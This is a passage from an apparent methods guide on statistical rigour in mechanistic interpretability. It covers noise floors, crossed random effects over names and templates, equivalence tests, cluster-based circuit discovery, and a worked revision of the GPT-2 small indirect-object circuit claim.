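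Some methods average over wordings to reduce the noise they introduce. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) averages gradients over paraphrases of each prompt before ranking the model's components. In GPT-2 small, the ten highest-ranked heads all belonged to the published indirect-object circuit. But the method assumes that paraphrases share the same computation, so it can't test whether they do.

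### Noise floors for faithfulness

Faithfulness scores need a similar comparison. In their transfer tests, Rai and colleagues compared each shortfall with a noise floor. To estimate the floor, they kept a variant's own circuit fixed, drew two bootstrap samples from that variant's 200 test prompts, and took the difference between the circuit's faithfulness on the two samples. They repeated this 2,000 times and set the floor at the 95th percentile of the differences.

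The floor ranged from 1.3 percentage points for addition to 21.9 for questions about which object is in which box, with a median of 5.6. On one further variant, where colours identify the boxes, the floor for Qwen2.5-7B was about 122 points. The empty circuit scored almost as well as the full model, so the faithfulness formula divided by a number close to zero. Rai and colleagues left out that pair of variants because no shortfall could have exceeded the floor.

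Because the circuit stays fixed, the floor leaves out the variation from finding it on a different set of prompts. Méloux and colleagues showed that this variation can be large. The floor probably overstates the noise from choosing test prompts, because it uses two independent samples. The real comparison runs both circuits on the same test prompts, so much of that noise cancels out.

Noise in the test prompts is still unlikely to explain most of the failures. If it were the only cause, about seven of the 272 directions that Rai and colleagues tested (roughly one in 40) should have exceeded the floor, but 100 did. To include noise from the circuit search as well, a researcher could find several circuits per variant and measure how well each one works on new prompts from its own variant.

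### Extreme scores on single prompts

On single prompts, faithfulness can vary far more than these floors suggest. Wu and colleagues measure it as

unfaithfulness = |1 − effect in the circuit ÷ effect in the full model|

where the effect is the change in the output when the original prompt replaces the corrupted one. A perfect circuit scores 0. On one agreement prompt, a circuit with 31 connections scored 0.27, but the score rose to around 80 when they allowed more connections.

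Extreme unfaithfulness scores arise mostly because the circuit's error is divided by the full model's effect. Suppose the full model's effect is 0.50 on one prompt and 0.01 on another, and the circuit is off by 0.20 on both. The unfaithfulness is 0.4 on the first prompt and 20 on the second. Wu and colleagues found that the most extreme scores usually came from prompts on which the full model's effect was close to zero. The circuit's error before division tended to be smaller on those prompts.

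They also found a separate circuit for each prompt, so no other prompt could influence the result, and the scores still varied widely. Averaging over dissimilar prompts therefore can't be the main cause of the variation. This supports their view that the extreme scores are largely harmless, at least as evidence about the circuit. But a prompt on which the model shows almost no effect may still be interesting. For example, the model has almost no preference between Lisa and Katie, and a researcher who discarded every prompt with a small effect would never have found that pair.

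When comparing names or templates, researchers should therefore report the gap between circuit and model in the original units as well as the percentage.

### Names and templates are samples

So far the question has been whether two particular templates differ. Researchers usually want to draw conclusions about templates in general, and for that, the number of templates matters more than the number of prompts.

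Psychologists have dealt with this problem for decades. Suppose an experimenter tests whether people read nouns faster than verbs, using 20 of each. With enough readers, the experimenter can be very sure that people read these 20 nouns faster than these 20 verbs, but these nouns might just be easy ones. In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark gave the name "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" to the mistake of generalizing from such a result to all nouns and verbs. The analysis treats the readers, but not the words, as a sample from a larger population.

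Forster and Dickinson showed how serious this mistake can be in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, where they simulated experiments in which the true effect was zero. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for variation in only the people or only the words gave false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. Researchers kept making the mistake after Clark's warning. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, point out that studies of attitudes use photographs of particular people, yet their analyses seldom account for the possibility that other photographs might have given different results.

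Their solution is to treat both the participants and the stimuli as random samples. Statisticians call these crossed random effects if every participant sees every stimulus. In an interpretability experiment, names and templates can take those two roles, with every name appearing in every template. The result for template t and name n is then

result = overall average + effect of template t + effect of name n + remainder

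The remaining variation comes from specific combinations of name and wording, such as a name that causes problems in only one sentence. It isn't measurement error, since a model normally gives the same scores each time it processes the same prompt.

Let σ<sub>t</sub>, σ<sub>n</sub> and σ<sub>e</sub> be the standard deviations of the template effects, the name effects and the remainders. With T templates and N names, the standard error (SE) of the overall average follows from

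SE² = σ<sub>t</sub>²/T + σ<sub>n</sub>²/N + σ<sub>e</sub>²/(TN)

Each term shrinks only when the researcher samples more of its source of variation. Suppose the result is the drop in logit difference after removing a head, with σ<sub>t</sub> = 0.8, σ<sub>n</sub> = 0.5 and σ<sub>e</sub> = 1.0.

| Templates | Names | Prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.80 |
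| 15 | 7 | 105 | 0.30 |
| 15 | 100 | 1,500 | 0.21 |

With one template, adding 900 names barely reduces the standard error. Spreading about 100 prompts over 15 templates cuts it by more than half with almost no extra computation.

The fallacy also makes a poor design look precise. With one template and 1,000 names, the results have a standard deviation of about 1.12, the square root of 0.5² + 1.0². Dividing by the square root of 1,000 gives an apparent standard error of 0.035. The true standard error is 0.80, about 23 times as large. The apparent figure leaves out the variation between templates, which can't be estimated from only one template.

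Whether to include the template term depends on the claim. If the claim covers only the 15 templates in the study, the term drops out and the standard error in the last row falls from 0.21 to about 0.06. A title that refers to "the indirect-object circuit" makes a broader claim, which requires the term.

### Choosing the numbers

A pilot study can estimate the three standard deviations. If the pilot uses every name in every template, the variance of the template averages should be about σ<sub>t</sub>² + σ<sub>e</sub>²/N. For example, if that variance is 0.65, σ<sub>e</sub> is 1 and there are 100 names, then σ<sub>t</sub>² is about 0.65 − 0.01 = 0.64. The same calculation works for names, and mixed-effects software can handle designs with missing combinations. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) reviews such designs and their statistical power.

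For a fixed number of prompts, the best design makes the first two terms of the formula equal, so that

T ÷ N = σ<sub>t</sub>² ÷ σ<sub>n</sub>²

In the example, the ratio is 2.56, so 100 prompts would ideally consist of about 16 templates with six names each. To reach a standard error of 0.20 with 100 names, the researcher would need 18 templates.

These numbers are only as accurate as the pilot estimates behind them. If template effects are normally distributed, an estimate of σ<sub>t</sub> from 15 templates is typically off by about 19%, and one from four templates by about 40%. A pilot with a single template can't estimate σ<sub>t</sub> at all.

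To test whether a property matters, the researcher should apply the formula to the difference the property makes. For gender, this is the average for men's names minus the average for women's names within each template. A template that raises both averages equally doesn't change this difference, so σ<sub>t</sub> now measures how much the gender gap varies between templates. It may be much smaller than before, in which case fewer templates are needed. Each side of the comparison also needs several examples, because with only one man's name and one woman's name, any difference could be due to those two names. Wells and Windschitl (1999) recommend using several instances of any category whose members might vary.

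The formula also assumes that the templates are a random sample from the population the claim is about. Usually one researcher wrote them all, so they share that researcher's habits. All 15 of the original indirect-object templates join the names with "and", so even a small standard error doesn't show that the result holds when the names are joined another way. Asking several people to write templates, or taking sentences from real text, would make the sample more varied.

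### How many wrappers a comparison of models needs

Noël used the same kind of calculation to ask how many wrappers a researcher needs in order to compare models on evaluation awareness. Here the quantity of interest is the difference between models, and the wrappers and scoring prompts are the samples. With k wrappers and n blocks of scoring prompts, the formula is

reliability = σ<sub>m</sub>² ÷ (σ<sub>m</sub>² + σ<sub>mw</sub>²/k + σ<sub>mi</sub>²/n + σ<sub>res</sub>²/(kn))

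The first term, σ<sub>m</sub>², is the variance between models after averaging over everything else. The second, σ<sub>mw</sub>², measures how much the differences between models change with the wrapper, and σ<sub>mi</sub>² does the same for the scoring prompts. The last term is the remaining variance. A reliability of 1 means that a new set of wrappers and prompts would produce the same ranking of models, and 0 means that the ranking is pure noise. A wrapper that raises every model's score equally doesn't change the ranking, so the formula leaves out that effect.

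Only 0.8% of the variance in scores across four Qwen2.5 models came from differences between the models. With one wrapper and one block of scoring prompts, the reliability was 0.018. Unlimited scoring prompts would raise it only to 0.021, because the model-by-wrapper variance σ<sub>mw</sub>² is about 45 times as large as the model variance σ<sub>m</sub>². Unlimited wrappers would raise it to 0.541.

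Noël aimed for a reliability of 0.80, a conventional standard. Given the variance he measured between the Qwen2.5 models, adding wrappers alone can't achieve that. If the models differ as much as published scores suggest, about nine wrappers are enough. For four OLMo-2 models, which differed more, the measured variances implied that ten wrappers were needed.

"Nine or ten wrappers" therefore rests on two sets of four models, and the figure of nine is also based on a larger difference between models than Noël found. Four values give a very imprecise estimate of variance. If they come from a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval runs from about a third of the estimate to 14 times it. In the other results, the model's share of the variance also differed a lot between families, at 3.2% in six Qwen3 models and 13.1% in the OLMo-2 models.

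Low reliability can also mean that the models are alike. If four models had the same evaluation awareness, σ<sub>m</sub>² would be zero and no number of wrappers would produce a reliable ranking. The large σ<sub>mw</sub>² is more informative because it shows that the models' relative scores depend on the wrapper.

Noël's 36 wrappers reuse the same 12 framings, so they aren't 36 independent wordings, just as 15 templates in two name orders aren't 30 independent templates. Treating the wrappers as independent gave a reliability of 0.629 for the full design, compared with 0.257 for the correct analysis. When he analysed the two kinds of framing separately, the requirement rose to 56 evaluation framings.

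Like wording, the details of the analysis are a hidden choice. Noël wrote 12 versions of the analysis that all fitted the published descriptions but differed in details such as which layers and tokens they included. The choice between them accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single source.

### Showing that a property doesn't matter

A small or noisy experiment that compares two groups of names will often find no statistically significant difference, even when the property that distinguishes the groups matters a great deal. Such a result is therefore not enough to conclude that the property is irrelevant.

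The transfer test by Rai and colleagues counts a transfer as successful if the shortfall in faithfulness stays below the noise floor, so the test is easier to pass on a noisier variant. With a floor of 21.9 points, a circuit could lose 20 points of faithfulness and still count as transferring.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof:

1. Before looking at the results, choose a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter for the claim.
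2. Estimate the difference and its 90% confidence interval, using a standard error that allows for the sampling of names and templates.
3. Conclude that the difference is negligible only if the whole interval lies inside the margin.

The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. One tests whether the difference is above the lower limit, and the other tests whether it is below the upper limit. In this invented example, the margin is 0.35 in either direction, about a tenth of GPT-2 small's average logit difference on the indirect-object task.

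| Difference | Standard error | 90% interval | Statistically significant? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.36 to 0.96 | no | undecided |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.12 | no | negligible |
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.07 to 0.13 | yes | real but negligible |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.57 to 1.23 | yes | the property matters |

The first two rows would look the same in a paper that reported only significance, but only the second supports an irrelevance assumption. The third row's result is common in interpretability, where prompts are easy to produce and a large enough experiment will detect almost any difference. These intervals use the large-sample multiplier of 1.645, which should be about 1.76 with 15 templates.

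An early version of Noël's paper recommended leaving the first and last layers out of the score. When he tested this on new wrappers, the interval for the change in reliability ran from −0.283 to 0.244. He withdrew the recommendation because the result didn't show whether it helped, hurt or made no difference.

Noël also describes changing a test after it failed. To decide whether a wrapper's trend with model size was stable, he first required its sign to agree across random halves of the scoring prompts at least 75% of the time, but it agreed only 70% of the time. He then looked only at the quarter of wrappers with the steepest trends and required 90%, which they passed with 97.8% on the same measurements. He reported this and went back to a different measure with its original threshold, but readers normally have no way to know that a test was changed. Writing down the margin beforehand,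 with a date, prevents the problem.

An equivalence test on an average can miss effects that cancel out across templates, so the researcher should also report how much the difference varies between templates. If its standard deviation is 0.8, the difference in a new template could be 1.5 in either direction, however precisely the study measured the average. This spread matters most to someone applying the circuit to a sentence outside the study.

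### Groups found by searching

The opposite mistake is to search many names and templates for one that behaves differently, then treat the most extreme as a discovery. Suppose 100 names all have the same true average, and each measured average has a standard error of 0.3. By chance, the lowest will typically be about 2.5 standard errors, or 0.75, below the rest. At a 5% significance level, about five names will seem to differ from the others. If the researcher then tests all 4,950 pairs of names, about 250 will seem unusual.

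A correction for multiple comparisons can reduce false positives. The simplest one divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, so at a level of 0.05, each of 100 names would need a p-value below 0.0005. But the correction works only if the researcher counts every comparison, including those that looked uninteresting and were left out of the paper. It also doesn't fix overestimates like the first estimate of the failure rate for "keys", which was too large because the search tends to pick names whose measured effects are extreme by chance.

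Fresh data solve both problems, because a name that did badly by chance in the first sample is no more likely than any other name to do badly in the second. The claim determines which data count as fresh. Data for testing a claim about the name Lisa should put Lisa in new templates, paired with new names. A claim about rare names has to be tested on rare names that weren't in the original search, since retesting the original ones would only confirm something about those names.

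Searches that group prompts automatically need a further control, because any split of a dataset will give somewhat different circuits. Rai and colleagues grouped prompts by which connections had the highest scores, without using information about which variant each prompt came from. They focused on the seven pairs of variants in which neither circuit had transferred to the other. The groups matched the variants well. All the indirect-object prompts and 87–99% of the box prompts fell into a group dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups.

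They then found a circuit for each group and tested it on new prompts. In four of the seven pairs, different circuits clearly worked on different variants, and a fifth pair showed a weaker pattern. But when they split the prompts at random, two of the seven pairs also showed a boundary. In pairs where at least one circuit had transferred, the groups weren't consistently more distinct than random ones. Without the random splits, some of those groups could have been mistaken for separate mechanisms.

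## Deciding what to do when an assumption fails

If results differ between two names or two wordings by more than noise would explain, the finding no longer covers every prompt in the study. The researcher then has to decide what the evidence still supports, which depends on how the assumption failed.

| What the tests found | Response |
|---|---|
| The result holds on the tested prompts but not on others | Narrow the claim |
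| The same components do the work, but scores differ between fillers or templates | Report the results separately |
| The property went along with the target in the data | Balance the property and repeat the experiment |
| Different prompts seem to need different components or signals | Split the data and look for several mechanisms |
| The output changes reliably, but controls don't support the explanation | Withdraw the mechanism and keep the behavioural finding |

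One study may need several of these, since a claim can be too broad in one respect and wrong in another.

### Narrowing the claim and separating the results

Narrowing the claim takes no extra computation. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent work out what each component of six published circuits does, then compared its answers with the human researchers' labels. One disagreement concerned an attention head in Pythia-160M that an earlier study of the indirect-object task had labelled a "previous token" head. On 150 samples of general text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The label may still be correct for indirect-object prompts, but it shouldn't be used without saying where it applies.

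A narrower claim still has to be useful. If a researcher drops every name that fails, the claim becomes true of the remaining names by construction. "One-token first names" is a better boundary than "the 93 names that worked" because a reader can apply it to a new prompt and test the claim.

Separate results for each prompt type matter even inside the boundary, because a pooled score can hide a failure on one type. Rai and colleagues used direct patching to find a circuit in GPT-2 small on prompts that pooled the two name orders, ABBA and BABA. The circuit scored 0.94 on pooled test prompts, 0.95 on BABA prompts and 0.57 on ABBA prompts. An even mixture should score closer to the middle of that range, so the pool probably contained far more BABA prompts or gave them far more weight.

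One remedy is to balance the data by using equal numbers of each order. Balancing works well when a property is only correlated with the target, as it did for the probes trained on equal numbers of male and female surgeons. It works less well when the property changes the mechanism, because a circuit found on balanced data can score well on both kinds of prompt by including a mechanism for each.

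### Why faithfulness doesn't reveal a mixture

The circuit that Rai and colleagues found using a 50/50 mixture of addition and box questions was faithful to both tasks (0.92 and 0.70), although it combined two mechanisms.

A circuit search run on a mixture of two tasks can return two mechanisms as one circuit. Suppose one connection scores 10 on addition prompts and 0 on box prompts, and another scores the reverse. Each averages 5 over an even mixture, while a connection that matters to neither task averages 0.1, so a search that allows enough connections keeps the first two. On an addition prompt, the box connections in the resulting circuit contribute little. Faithfulness doesn't reveal this because it measures whether the circuit is sufficient, and a circuit with both mechanisms is sufficient for both tasks. Scoring each prompt separately doesn't reveal it either, because every prompt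 can score well.

The mixture doesn't have to be even. Rai and colleagues looked for circuits in GPT-2 small using mixtures of indirect-object prompts and repeated sequences. When indirect-object prompts made up 30% of the data, the resulting circuit was 88% as faithful on them as a circuit found on that task alone. At 40%, the two circuits were equally faithful on them.

All ten model and task-pair combinations tested with EAP-IG followed this pattern to some degree, and no circuit from an even mixture scored below 0.46 on either task. With the cruder EAP, two of nine combinations didn't follow it. One was the mixture of addition and boxes in Llama, where the circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on boxes. A low score can therefore sometimes reveal a mixture, but a high score is no evidence of a single mechanism.

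Instead of averaging over prompts, Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, find a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and keep the components that appear in at least a chosen share of those circuits. A 90% threshold removes a component that only half of the prompts use, whereas an average might keep it. If the prompts are split evenly between two mechanisms, many components should drop out as the threshold passes 50%, which would be a useful warning of the mixture. But the threshold doesn't identify which prompts use the same mechanism.

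### Data-driven Circuit Discovery

Rai and colleagues propose a method for finding those groups, called Data-driven Circuit Discovery (DCD). It groups the prompts before searching for circuits. Their version works as follows:

1. **Score every connection on every prompt.** EAP-IG normally averages these scores over the dataset, but DCD keeps them separate. Each prompt then has a list of 32,491 scores in GPT-2 small, or about a million in Llama-3.1-8B.
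2. **Keep the important connections.** For each prompt, mark the smallest set that holds 99% of the total score, ignoring signs. If five connections score 60, −30, 9.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the first three hold 99.5%, so they get a 1 and the others a 0.
3. **Compress the lists.** Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, reduces each list to 20 numbers.
4. **Cluster the prompts.** The k-means algorithm puts prompts with similar numbers in the same group. To choose how many groups to use, the researcher compares how tight the clusters are with how tight they would be in randomly scattered data.
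5. **Find one circuit per group**, using an ordinary search method.
6. **Cross-test the circuits.** Run every circuit on held-out prompts of every kind, and do the same with circuits from random groups of the same sizes.

The method never uses the task labels. The researcher looks at them only at the end, to see what the prompts in each group have in common.

In all three models, every DCD cluster contained prompts from only one task. In GPT-2 small, the circuits from indirect-object clusters were faithful on indirect-object prompts but had near-zero faithfulness on almost all sequence prompts, and the sequence circuits showed the reverse. Circuits from random groups worked on both tasks, as expected, since each group contained prompts from both.

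Within a task, the results were less consistent. Names and "Person X" labels fell into separate clusters in all three models. ABBA and BABA prompts roughly separated in GPT-2 small but shared a cluster in Qwen and Llama. In Qwen, the circuit for each name order came within 0.04 of the other order's own circuit. The effect of name order in GPT-2 small may therefore not carry over to larger models, at least at the level of connections. For questions about boxes, the clusters isolated the first and last positions in the list and mixed the middle ones.

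DCD's biggest practical weakness is choosing the number of groups. On sets with only two or three variants, the automatic rule typically chose about ten groups, so Rai and colleagues set the number of groups to the number of variants, which they knew because they had written the prompts. A researcher looking for an unknown mechanism doesn't know that number. The tests therefore show only that DCD can recover some boundaries when given the right number of groups.

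The clusters also depend on the scores from the first step. Two prompts might end up in different groups because the gradient estimates are poor, or because one prompt is longer than the other. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the clusters as hypotheses about mechanisms, especially since random groups sometimes showed a boundary too. A cluster is a reason to run a patching experiment, such as swapping one signal between two groups to see whether the receiving heads can still use it.

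### When to give up the mechanism

Sometimes no grouping makes the explanation hold, but the behavioural result may still be sound. For example, ronakrm's finding about Lisa and Katie doesn't depend on knowing which head is responsible. Likewise, the word "keys" changes what the model outputs next, whatever the cryptographic feature does.

It is also right to withdraw the claim about the mechanism when the circuits are too poor to compare. Rai and colleagues found that six of the seven EAP circuits for indirect-object prompts in GPT-2 small scored below 0.3 on the kind of prompt used to find them, and the worst scored −0.85. If a circuit scores poorly on the kind of prompt used to find it, its failure on other prompts is no evidence of a second mechanism. A better search method might still find one, so researchers should report that the mechanism is unknown.

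### Does a task have a circuit at all?

Researchers agree that wording can change a circuit, but they disagree about what to conclude from this. In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, the first version of their study of name order, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) conclude that none of the three models they studied has a single circuit for the indirect-object task. They propose studying prompts instead of tasks.

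The best argument for tracing each prompt separately is that a researcher can group individual traces later but can't recover them from an average. Separate traces also leave open whether the prompts share a mechanism. Saving compute is a weaker reason to average, because the method needs only one run of the model per prompt. Results about single prompts might not generalise. The proposed answer is that the circuits fall into a few families, and that a researcher can describe each family by its most typical member, the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others in the family.

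That answer works better for some models than others. In Gemma-2 2B, circuits for the same template were barely more alike than circuits from the whole dataset, so a typical circuit may not be very representative. The conclusion also depends on what counts as part of a circuit. The families were clearest when Franco and colleagues compared both signals and connections, and less clear when they compared only components or only connections. One head in GPT-2 small received almost the same signals in both name orders. Someone who defines a circuit as a set of heads could reasonably report one circuit with two settings from these results.

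Wu and colleagues are more pessimistic and conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable. A model may have learned several procedures for a set of prompts that people treat as one task because a person could solve them all with one procedure. Testing more templates therefore can't guarantee how the model will handle the next one. This matters most to anyone editing a circuit to change a model's behaviour, because the edit may have no effect, or a different one, when a user words the request differently.

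Wu and colleagues propose defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. This would replace a human judgement with something researchers can measure, though they accept that there is no principled way yet to tell which templates share a circuit. But if a task is whatever a circuit handles, then "this circuit performs the task" is true by definition. The claim becomes informative only when the researcher can describe the prompts in some other way, such as "sentences in which the answer follows 'and'", and predict which new prompts belong. Researchers can already use Wu and colleagues' more modest suggestion that the more the circuits for different templates overlap, the more confidence a researcher can have in an edit.

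A third view is that the experiment was sound but the claims were too broad. Patching needs controlled prompts, because it shows what a component carries only if the researcher knows how the two prompts differ. In a collection of natural sentences, names, grammar and length would all change at once, and the name movers would have been much harder to find. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that there was never a prior reason to expect a circuit to generalise beyond the prompts used to find it. When they looked for new circuits on prompts that mention the right name more than once, those circuits contained every head in the original. On this view, the circuit found in the narrow experiment holds up, but it is a mistake to call it "the" circuit for the task.

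This is a good defence of narrow datasets, but it doesn't address differences within them. The original controlled dataset included both name orders, and analysing them together still produced one algorithm for what look like two ways of selecting a name. Controlling a dataset protects a conclusion only from the effects of properties the researcher holds fixed or analyses separately.

How much a failed assumption matters depends on how the result will be used. A narrow set of prompts is enough to show that GPT-2 small has heads that copy names. Explaining one strange output requires tracing that prompt, and anyone who plans to edit the model needs results from wordings that weren't used to find the circuit.

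### A routine for every study

These steps run roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

1. **Write down the claim and the properties it leaves out.** This takes no computation.
2. **Run the model on every filler, or on a large sample.** This takes one run per prompt. Record the most likely next word as well as the logit difference, and break the results down by name, object and template. A pilot can show how many of each the study needs.
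3. **Run the existing circuit or probe on the same groups.** Report the gap between circuit and model for each group, not just the overall faithfulness.
4. **Swap activations between prompts that differ in one suspect property.** This takes a few runs per pair. Include a swap that should change the answer, so that an inactive component can't pass.
5. **Find a circuit for each template and cross-test them.** EAP needs two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt, and EAP-IG repeats the gradient calculation several times. Repeat the search on separate batches from the same template to measure the noise.
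6. **Search for groups that nobody suspected.** Use DCD or trace single prompts, and compare the results with random groups.
7. **Check the important results by patching each connection directly.** In GPT-2 small this takes about 32,000 runs per prompt. Rai and colleagues couldn't afford it on their larger models.

Not every study needs all seven steps. If step 2 shows that the model can't do the task with half the names, the researcher should revise the claim before running a circuit search. A study that claims only a difference in behaviour can stop after step 2. A study that claims one mechanism handles many wordings needs at least steps 4 and 5.

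The report should then include:

- the claim, with the range of prompts it covers
- the properties that varied, those that stayed fixed and those that nobody tested
- scores for each filler and template, with their spread and in the original units
- the difference expected from noise alone
- every test that failed, and how the claim changed as a result
- the prompts and the model's output on each

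### One claim, before and after

The claim to test is "GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object by removing the repeated name." It leaves out which names appear, their order, how the sentence joins them, and what happens if both names repeat.

The last of these tests the algorithm most directly. Nainani and colleagues added a remark such as "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, so that both names repeat and the algorithm has no answer. Another version mentions Mary three times. These are the average logit differences on 200 prompts of each kind:

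| Prompts | Full model | Published circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Mary twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Mary three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The extra mentions weaken the model's preference for Mary but don't remove it. Nainani and colleagues write that the model prefers the right name about 89% of the time when both names repeat. That figure is an average logit difference of 2.1 converted to a probability, not a count of right answers. Wang and colleagues had earlier counted errors on similar prompts and found that the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary prompts.

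The circuit's success is misleading because the test removes information that would interfere with the right answer. To score the circuit, the researcher replaces everything outside it with averages. The duplicate token heads keep only their input from the second "John", so the information that "Mary" also repeats never reaches them. In the full model, one S-inhibition head divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John". In the isolated circuit, it attends mainly to "John", which leads to the right answer. A faithfulness well above 1 is a sign of this kind of problem, since the circuit is supposed to match the full model's performance.

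Nainani and colleagues found circuits separately for the new prompts. These circuits had all the original heads, plus connections from the extra words. Their edge overlap with the original circuit was 92% when the prompt mentioned Mary twice and 85% when it mentioned her three times. The list of heads can therefore stay, but the description of what they do has to change.

Together with the earlier results, this affects every part of the claim:

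| Part of the claim | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| "GPT-2 small identifies" | It usually prefers the right name, but Lisa and Katie are nearly tied | Report by pair of names |
| "the indirect object" | The original templates all join the names with "and", and the circuit does much worse on "Person X" | Narrow the claim |
| "by removing" | The signals that select the name differ between ABBA and BABA order | Split by name order |
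| "the repeated name" | The model usually prefers Mary even when both names repeat | Withdraw this part |

A version that fits the evidence is longer:

The 15 original templates join two one-token first names with "and". On these, GPT-2 small usually ranks the indirect object above the subject, though not for every pair of names. The S-inhibition heads make the name movers attend less to the subject. The signal from the S-inhibition heads depends mostly on where the subject first appeared and partly on which name it is. The model seems to select the other name differently depending on whether the subject or the indirect object comes first. Repetition helps mark the subject, but a repeated name can still be the answer.

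The old claim gave no reason to expect a correct answer when both names repeat. The new claim is consistent with a correct answer but doesn't predict how often the model will give one. In published results, the success rate ranges from 68% to about 95%, depending on how the second "Mary" is added to the sentence.
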